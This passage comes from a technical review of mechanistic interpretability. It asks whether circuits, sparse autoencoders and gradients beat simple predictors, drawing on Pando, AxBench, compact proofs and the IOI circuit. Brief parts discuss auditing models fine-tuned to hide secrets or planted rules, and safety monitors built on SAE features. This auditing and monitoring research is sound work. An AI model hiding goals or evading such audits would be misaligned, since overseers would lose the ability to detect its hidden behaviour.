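| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 6.5 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 6.4 | 23.4 |
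| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 3.6 | 22.7 |

Ten examples are nearly enough to find a one-field rule, so a tool has little to add. A four-field tree has 15 decision points, and each one that involves a number needs its own threshold. RelP helps identify the fields, but the thresholds still have to come from the examples. RelP's effect on accuracy therefore understates how much it reveals about the rule.

### Why gradients helped

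The gradient method measures how much the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" would change if the representation of an input token changed slightly. RelP calculates a modified version of the same quantity. The researchers added up the scores of the tokens in each field. If a model's decision doesn't depend on a car's colour, a small change to the representation of "black" should have little effect, so colour should get a low score.

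The other tools' outputs mostly reflected what the input was about. For one model, the decision to buy depended only on whether the car was used. When the input described a used BMW, the SAE produced features with labels such as "references to the BMW brand and its products". Such features are likely to be active on that text whatever rule the model follows.

To test this explanation, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that each tool gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 car-buying models. Some fields might always score high, so the team first calculated how much of the variation in scores was explained by which field was being scored. They then calculated how much more was explained by whether that field was in the rule.

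| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE features that are active here but rare elsewhere | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

They also checked how well the scores separated cases where a field was in the rule from cases where it was not. Averaged across the ten fields, RelP gave the higher score to the case with the field in the rule 90% of the time, and gradients did so 85% of the time. The SAE methods did so 50% to 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

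This analysis doesn't involve GPT-5.1, so a failure to read the output properly doesn't fully explain the SAE results. But the analysis depends on the feature descriptions, because a field's SAE score comes from features whose descriptions mention that field. It would miss a feature that influenced the decision but had a vague or incorrect description.

Gradients also have an advantage because they estimate how the output would change if the input changed, and Pando doesn't let predictors change an input and run the model again. Doing so would reveal the relevant fields directly. Zhong and colleagues used this method to establish which fields mattered, giving one field 10,000 random values while keeping the others fixed. An auditor who can query a model freely should therefore compare gradients with a simple predictor that chooses its own queries. Zhong and colleagues name this kind of querying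 as a next step.

### An upper limit on the gain

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve accuracy:

gain ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

X is a new input and Y is the model's yes-or-no decision on it. D is the set of labelled examples, V is any explanation the model gives, and W is the tool's output. The gain is the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y given D, V, W and X, minus the accuracy of the best possible predictor given only D, V and X.

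The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. It is in nats here because the logarithms are natural. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. If a tool provides 0.005 nats, it can add at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the more probable answer. Its accuracy on an input is therefore ½ plus the distance between the probability of "yes" and ½. A tool can't increase this accuracy, on average, by more than it shifts the probability. By Pinsker's inequality, the shift is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the tool. The average of that divergence is the mutual information, and an average of square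 roots can't exceed the square root of the average.

The actual gain in accuracy can almost equal the limit. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely given the examples, and the tool's output always raises the probability of one of them to 55%. Accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, a gain of 5 points. The information is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.5) = 0.00501 nats, for which the limit is 5.0 points.

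The bound can also be far higher than the actual gain. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 80% given the examples, and the tool's output changes this to 70% or 90%, equally often. The best answer is "yes" either way, so accuracy doesn't improve. Yet the output provides 0.032 nats of information, for which the bound allows a gain of 12.7 points. A score based on the predicted probabilities, such as KL divergence, would reflect the tool's contribution.

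The formula also helps explain why more examples reduce the gain. A tool can't provide more information about a decision than the examples leave uncertain, so the limit falls towards zero as the examples determine the rule.

The limit applies only to the best possible predictors, and GPT-5.1 is not one. An ideal predictor would need at least 0.0044 nats of new information to gain 4.7 points. GPT-5.1 might gain the same amount from a tool that provides no new information, if the output helps it find a pattern already in the examples. It might also fail to use information that the output contains.

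### Limits of the test and a defence of circuits

All 720 models are versions of one small model with planted rules, and a network might store such a rule differently from what it learns in ordinary training. The inputs also suit gradients, because each field corresponds to particular words. One member of Zhong's team says in an account of the project that this makes the negative results more trustworthy than the positive ones, since gradients may help less in a real audit.

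The negative results have weaknesses too. The researchers used SAEs and circuit-tracing components trained on Gemma before the fine-tuning, so these may lack features for the new rules. They also had to shorten the circuit traces to about 200,000 tokens, which is still a lot for a language model to interpret. Using these tools differently might give better results, and Zhong and colleagues have released their code and more than 1,000 fine-tuned models for others to test.

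A defender of circuits could reply that circuits are not meant for predicting decisions from a few examples. Researchers test a circuit by removing part of the network and observing the effect, which Pando does not do. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, one participant argues that explaining an important part of a behaviour, or just the gist, may be enough to be useful. Another wants researchers to apply interpretability methods to a useful task and compare them with the alternatives.

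The importance of Pando's results therefore depends on what a tool is for. They are little evidence against the 26-head IOI circuit, which nobody proposed as a way to guess a hidden rule from ten prompts. They are more serious for tools that researchers recommend for auditing, because an auditor needs to know what a model will do in untested cases.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on behaviour that arose without special training. The investigator, a language model, searched responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour and then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B's explanation of a program containing the function randomNum(max, min) gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only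 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by 15 or less. Some predictors could also use a tool up to five times: SAEs, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) or natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words.

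None of the tools led to better predictions than the conversation alone, for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings didn't change it.

Such tools had helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide a secret or an odd habit. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the hidden content can then appear in the activations but nowhere in the conversation, which makes it easy to spot. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually a feature of the prompt, which the predictor already has. The predictor still needs evidence of whether that feature causes the behaviour, and the tools rarely provided it. When an edit did change the behaviour, the causal link appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output only 0.6% of the time. The same explanation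 may apply to the SAE results in Pando, since its rules also depend on fields visible in the input.

All three tools read activations, so the study doesn't test gradients or circuits. The researchers also excluded methods that intervene on the model, because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict.

They also tested for a benefit from internal access by training Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own and each other's behaviour. If a model could use information about its own internal state, it should predict itself better than another model trained on the same data could, but the models showed no such advantage.

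### Simple baselines against sparse autoencoders

SAEs had already done poorly against simple methods on practical tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a text and steer a model to write about it. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a language model's ratings of how well the output includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. The table shows averages for Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

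| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Like the linear probe, it uses the network's activations, so the fact that it outperformed SAEs is not evidence that access to the internals is useless. The bag-of-words classifier only counts the words in the text, so it is a simple predictor in the strict sense. It detected concepts far better than SAE features chosen by description, and about as well as SAE features chosen with labelled examples.

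A language model wrote the texts containing the concepts, and Wu and colleagues note that the word counts benefit from regularities in such writing. They also attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their feature descriptions, which often name particular tokens and miss broader ideas.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested what SAEs add to a researcher's existing methods. For each of 113 classification datasets, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first without and then with SAE-based probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on 14 datasets, but including SAEs slightly lowered average test performance. SAEs also failed to help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising SAE results kept disappearing once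 the researchers found a strong baseline. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

Later steering results are more favourable. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts to select and label SAE features, and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. For several sets of topics, the SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting was still better, and its score also rose with the new labels, possibly because the labels were easier to understand. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, so it might also have risen with the new ones.

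Probes on raw activations are still better at detection than probes on SAE features. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that they scored higher on every predictive measure in a test about decisions to use tools, for both GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The paper's monitoring system still uses SAE features because they are easier to inspect.

*Position* (2025) offers another defence, arguing that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, as detection and steering require. Probes need labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of, so they can't easily replace SAEs for discovery. But discovery has a simple alternative too. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which researchers used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a model's behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description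 of the behaviour alone.

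## What a mechanism must show beyond prediction

Simple predictors have matched or beaten many mechanistic explanations at predicting a model's outputs, but researchers disagree about what this implies. Some treat the best simple predictor as a minimum standard that every explanation must meet. Others consider the comparison a category mistake. A third view is that statistics and mechanisms are used to answer different questions. A fourth is that an explanation is a simplified model, and its worth depends on which questions it can be used to answer correctly.

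### Prediction as a minimum standard

If a table predicts a network's outputs better than an account of its internals does, the account has missed something that affects the outputs. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into its definition of a mechanistic interpretation, which is a readable program that must at least give the same output as the network on nearly all inputs.

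The standard must limit the lookup table, though. A table that lists the network's answer to every possible input always agrees with the network, so no explanation can predict the network better. A fair comparison either uses inputs that were not available when the table was built or penalises each explanation for its length. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) penalises length. It considers a lookup table a good enough explanation of how a network recalls memorised facts, unless another explanation covers the same behaviour with a shorter total length.

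Partial explanations are harder to judge by their predictions. Someone who knows exactly what the three name mover heads do, and nothing else about GPT-2 small, may predict its answers less well than the one-line IOI rule does, even though the description of the heads is correct. The minimum standard of predicting as well as a simple rule makes sense for claims that a circuit accounts for a whole behaviour, which researchers support with faithfulness scores. Even then, a shortfall may come from the ablation rather than the explanation.

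### Whether the comparison is a category mistake

Philosophers of science have long distinguished prediction from explanation. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) repeats two standard examples. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. Given the sun's angle, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow or the length from the height, but the height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way around.

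Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply a similar distinction to neural networks. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour, whereas a summary of regularities only describes the behaviour. They define X as a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. A table of outputs contains no internal X to intervene on, so on this view it isn't a rival explanation to a circuit.

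A model can predict accurately without containing the right mechanism. Posner and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately, but probing indicated that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

The objection is sound, but it also applies to faithfulness scores, which are based on matching outputs too. Anyone who dismisses the table for this reason has to support the circuit with interventions on its individual parts.

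An account of a network's internals does not necessarily explain its behavior. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function without explaining what it does in a particular context.

The same kind of statistical model can also be either a simple predictor or part of a mechanistic explanation. Palumbo and colleagues studied a small transformer that judges whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula, which has at most five, makes the formula true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. Attention patterns were enough to interpret the first layer, which parses the formula clause by clause. For the second layer, which evaluates the possible assignments, the researchers fitted decision trees. A decision tree fitted to the inputs and outputs of the whole network would be a simple predictor, but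 one that is fitted to a single component and can replace it is part of a mechanistic explanation.

### Why a model behaves as it does, and how

The third view is that statistical and mechanistic accounts explain different things. In the invented text about dogs, "barked" follows "old dog" more often than any other word. If a model trained on that text continues "old dog" with "barked", the counts may explain why it learned to do so, and a circuit may explain how it produces the word. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses a similar division from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, and why, from the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs it.

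A claim about why a model makes a prediction is causal, but a good match between counts and predictions is only a correlation. One could test the claim by replacing every "old dog barked" in the training text with "old dog slept" and training the model again. If the new model predicts "slept" after "old dog", the counts after "old dog" were a cause of the original behaviour. If it still predicts "barked", the original model may have relied on a broader statistic, such as how often "barked" follows "dog" in general.

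Mechanistic and statistical accounts can conflict when they make claims about the same thing. For example, someone who says that trigram counts explain a model's behaviour may also mean that the model works like a trigram table and uses only the last two words. A circuit in which an attention head changes the answer by reading a word ten places back contradicts that claim.

### Explanations as simplified models

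*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops the pragmatic view into a general framework. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Researchers have to choose:

- the questions, and how much weight each one gets;
- the admissible explanations, such as circuits, linear probes or decision trees;
- a measure of error, which compares the explanation's answers with the true ones.

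The risk of an explanation is its average error:

risk = Σ weight(question) × error(network's answer, explanation's answer).

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. If even that risk is high, none of the admissible explanations is adequate. If several incompatible explanations share the lowest risk, the questions can't distinguish between them, and the researcher should report them all.

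Familiar scores fit this scheme. For circuit faithfulness, the question is what the model outputs, only parts of the network are allowed as explanations, and error can be measured by KL divergence. For interchange intervention accuracy, the question is what happens after internal values are swapped, and the error is the number of wrong answers. For Pando, the only questions are about decisions on new inputs. People who disagree about whether a table can compete with a circuit are then disagreeing about which questions matter.

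In a small example from the paper, two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The output therefore always equals the input. Three circuits reproduce every output: A alone with B fixed at 0, B alone with A fixed at 0, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no preference that treats them alike can break it because the two are interchangeable.

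Asking what happens under interventions can distinguish explanations that predict the same outputs. The table below covers every way of setting one component to 0 or 1. It also includes a simple predictor, the rule that the output equals the input whatever happens inside. Wrong predictions are in bold.

| Intervention | Input | Network | Rule | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
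| A set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| A set to 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with both components gets all eight right. The circuit with only A gets six, no more than the rule, which uses no information about the network's internals. Intervention tests therefore need a simple baseline too, and "nothing changes" is an obvious first choice.

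### A network with nothing to find

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, but the analysis had not corrected for testing so many places at once. Among 1,000 unrelated measurements, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

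*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some directions in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove the individual correlations, but it doesn't solve the problem with the probe, because a random network can pass on information that was already in the words.

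A better comparison is between the trained network and random copies of it. If c of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the 5% threshold. Three experiments used 100 copies. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

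In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, so training the layers had improved the predictions.

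A random network and a simple predictor are different controls, but both can show that a result depends on information already in the input. An explanation that outperforms the random-network control can still be wrong, because a method can identify the wrong mechanism in a network that has one.

### The realist reply

A realist would object that a trained network implements a particular algorithm, and that an explanation is right or wrong about that algorithm regardless of how useful it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who take a view of this kind, call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. Faithfulness in the usual sense requires only that the explanation's outputs match the network's.

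*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realists can accept its framework. Even if there is one true algorithm, researchers need evidence that singles it out, so realists have a particular reason to check whether their questions can distinguish the candidate algorithms. This is a practical problem. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

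The pragmatic view also has a weakness, because researchers can choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer. The framework only requires them to state their choice. However, they can't make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions can't reduce the number of explanations that do.

### Valid explanations and good ones

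Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation by four requirements. The one-line IOI rule meets two of them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Does the IOI rule meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the software around it | Yes |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network | No, only to names in the text |
| Causal-mechanistic | It follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output | No |
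| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out false | Yes |

Meeting all four doesn't make an explanation good. A record of every calculation a network performs on an input would meet them, but it would be as complicated as the network. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore list criteria for choosing between valid explanations. The most important, in their view, are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

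Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to data that nobody had when proposing it. Accuracy is the same probability for the data used to build the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

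log(accuracy) − complexity.

This penalises rescuing an explanation by adding exceptions. Suppose an account of IOI gives GPT-2 small a 0.87% chance of making an error on each prompt. Each error then lowers the account's accuracy score by just under 7 bits. Marking one prompt out of 26,000 as an exception takes log₂ 26,000, or 14.7 bits, so listing individual exceptions makes the account worse. A short clause that correctly predicts dozens of errors could improve it.

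They also value explanations that cover many observations together and draw on general laws. They find circuit explanations weak in both respects, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain.

### Four kinds of surplus

A mechanistic explanation could have explanatory surplus in any of the following ways.

| Surplus | Test | Weakness |
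|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions under intervention | Predict the effects of untried changes and compare with "nothing changes" | A change may put the network in a state it never normally enters |
| Reach to new inputs | Predict the model's answers and errors on unfamiliar inputs | A simple rule may have just as much reach |
| Brevity | Add the length of the account to the length of the corrections it needs | The total depends on what the account may use for free |
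| Location of the cause | Replace a part with its description and check the output | Several parts may each be sufficient |

### Predictions under intervention

Networks often have backup components that compensate when others are ablated, so a baseline that always predicts no change can be hard to beat. A stronger baseline is a table of past experiments. For a circuit of 26 heads, the table could list the effect of ablating each head alone, and the sum of these effects would predict the effect of ablating any group. The 26 heads form 325 pairs and about 67 million groups of all sizes, so nobody is likely to test every group.

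A mechanistic explanation adds something to a table of single-ablation effects if it predicts where summing those effects gives the wrong answer. For example, if either of two attention heads can do a job, ablating one alone has no effect, so the sum predicts no effect from ablating both. An explanation that identifies one head as the other's backup predicts a large effect. The prediction should come before the experiment, because adding a backup head to the explanation afterward only fits it to a known result.

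The intervention also has to be realistic enough to show how the network normally works. If the mapping between the network's internal values and the proposed mechanism is flexible enough, swapping those values can succeed even in a random network, so success on one type of intervention is not enough to establish the mechanism.

### Reach to new inputs

In modular addition, the rule "add, then take the remainder" already gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, so a proposed mechanism can add to the rule only if it predicts something besides that answer.

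Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add numbers modulo 59 with a variant of the rotation algorithm known as the "pizza" algorithm. For each frequency, the score of a possible answer c is proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/59.

The first factor depends on the difference between the two inputs. Both 30 + 30 and 45 + 15 equal 1 modulo 59, but for k = 1 the factor is 1 for the first pair and only 0.03 for the second. The explanation predicts that this frequency will contribute almost nothing to the second answer, while the arithmetic rule makes no such prediction. The network needs other frequencies to answer such pairs reliably, and Yip and colleagues found that it compensates by using secondary frequencies, which are twice the main ones.

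A researcher can usually find new inputs that suit a favoured explanation, so a test is more convincing if it uses inputs on which the rival statistical model was expected to do well.

### Brevity

A complete table for addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits, so the table needs about 87,000 bits. Because a + b equals b + a, 6,441 entries are enough, which reduces the total to about 44,000 bits.

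In a programming language where "%" gives the remainder, the formula "(a+b)%113" has nine characters. At 8 bits per character, that is 72 bits, about 1,200 times shorter than the full table. A fair comparison also counts the bits needed to correct the formula wherever the network's answer differs. If the network got ten pairs wrong, each correction would need 13.6 bits to identify the pair and 6.8 bits to record the network's answer. The formula and its corrections would still take only 276 bits.

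This is a strong argument against the table, but it doesn't support the rotation algorithm. That algorithm gives the same answers as the arithmetic rule and takes longer to describe, because the description must include its scoring formula and the network's frequencies. Specifying five of the 56 distinct frequencies alone takes 22 bits. The longer description is worthwhile only if the data to be explained include the network's scores for all possible answers. There are 1.4 million of these scores, and the arithmetic rule predicts only which one is highest for each pair.

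ARC combines the two costs in what it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The worked example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of those inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
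|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for ¾ of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the final explanation, one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so the circuit computes "something or its opposite", which is always true. This explanation depends on the pattern of NOT gates, even though that pattern hardly lowers the total by itself. Similarly, a correct but partial finding about a network may show almost no surplus until someone finds the rest.

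If complexity is measured in bits and the logarithm has base 2, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for being hard to vary gives essentially the same total with the opposite sign. Under both measures, it is hard to decide what to leave out of the count. The nine-character formula assumes a programming language, and a circuit assumes the network's weights, since a list of heads can't predict anything without them. Counting the weights makes the circuit enormous, while leaving them out makes it short but assumes that we have them, in which case we could predict the network's output by running it, without any explanation.

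### Compact proofs

One way around this is to give everyone the weights and count the computation they use. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation it takes to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it. On average, increasing a number by one gives it about 3.4 times as much attention.

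The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because attention takes a weighted average, if the network is correct on the relevant inputs of this kind, it must also be correct on inputs that mix their numbers. A still shorter proof uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so it groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case among them.

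| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Small numbers considered together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy because they must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that uses the most harmful possible values. A better explanation leaves less to assume, so it allows a tighter guarantee for the same amount of computation. Consistent with this, when a proof treated attention as depending only on a number's size, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks in which that was closer to true.

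A loose bound doesn't always mean the explanation is poor, because the guarantee also depends on mathematical skill. Without one algebraic trick for adding up worst cases, the 70.2% in the last row falls to 34.9%, with about the same number of operations.

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to modular addition. Earlier researchers had checked what the MLP does by running it on every pair of inputs, which Yip and colleagues do not count as understanding how it works. They found that each neuron acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve, and that this area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the required score. They used the rectangles' widths and positions, which come from the weights, to bound the approximation error without running every pair.

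Worst-case errors add up quickly, however. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst possible combination of small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. For this reason, ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks and prefers heuristic explanations, which assume that parts of a network don't interact in special ways unless someone has found that they do. Similar reasoning leads to the estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. ARC's heuristic estimates for the same type of network came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but the estimates carry no guarantee, and a later discovery about the network can overturn them.

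### Location of the cause

If researchers know which part of a network causes a behaviour, they can change that part. A successful probe doesn't identify the cause. Millière and Buckner compare a probe to a device that reads a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. The ripples contain information about the word, but the pond doesn't use it.

Palumbo and colleagues propose a stricter test. Each step in the explanation should give the same result as the corresponding part of the network, and replacing that part with the step should rarely change the output. Both conditions should hold for each step alone and together with all the steps before it, because errors can build up. Five steps that are each wrong on 2% of inputs could together be wrong on 10%. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues, who discovered the rotation algorithm, tested its steps separately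 but not cumulatively.

Of what a mechanistic explanation adds beyond prediction, the location of a computation is the least likely to apply to other networks. Training runs of the same model can use different numbers of attention heads for a task, so a claim about particular heads may hold for only one network, whereas an n-gram table may describe all of them.

### The IOI circuit and its one-line rival

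The one-line rule can only predict that an intervention changes nothing. That prediction is wrong when researchers alter the signals about John's position, which, according to the circuit, steer the name movers. It is nearly right when they ablate all three name movers. Wang and colleagues accommodated that result by adding the backup heads to the circuit. The circuit therefore predicts the effects of interventions better than the rule does, but imperfectly, since some ablations still affect the circuit and the full model very differently.

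The circuit has less of an advantage in predicting behavior on other kinds of prompts. A slightly modified version of the one-line rule also predicts the extra errors on prompts that mention Mary a second time, and neither the original circuit nor the original rule predicted that the object being handed over would matter.

The rule "the name that occurs once" is a shorter account than the list of heads if the model's weights are counted. Without them, the list is slightly shorter. Choosing 26 heads out of 144 takes about 95 bits and assigning each to one of seven groups takes another 73, while the phrase takes 200 bits at 8 bits per character. But a person can apply the phrase by hand, and the list gives no answers without millions of weights.

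Recording the corrections needed to make the rule's answers match the model's would take about 1,870 bits over 26,000 prompts. It would take about 1,770 bits starting from the original circuit's answers, and only about 1,000 starting from those of the circuit with 63 added components. The enlarged circuit agrees with the model less often than the rule does, but its corrections take fewer bits to record because it chooses the wrong name on just 445 prompts, which include three-quarters of the model's errors. The saving of roughly 870 bits over the rule is still tiny compared with the size of the weights.

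The circuit's clearest advantage over the rule is that it specifies where in the model the computation happens, and tests of individual groups of heads support the locations it gives. Because of the backup heads, the name movers are not the only possible source of the answer, much as with A and B in the example of the two copies. But a researcher who wanted to correct the model's errors by changing its internals could still start with the signals that Zhang and colleagues traced from the object to the S-inhibition heads, a starting point the rule doesn't provide.
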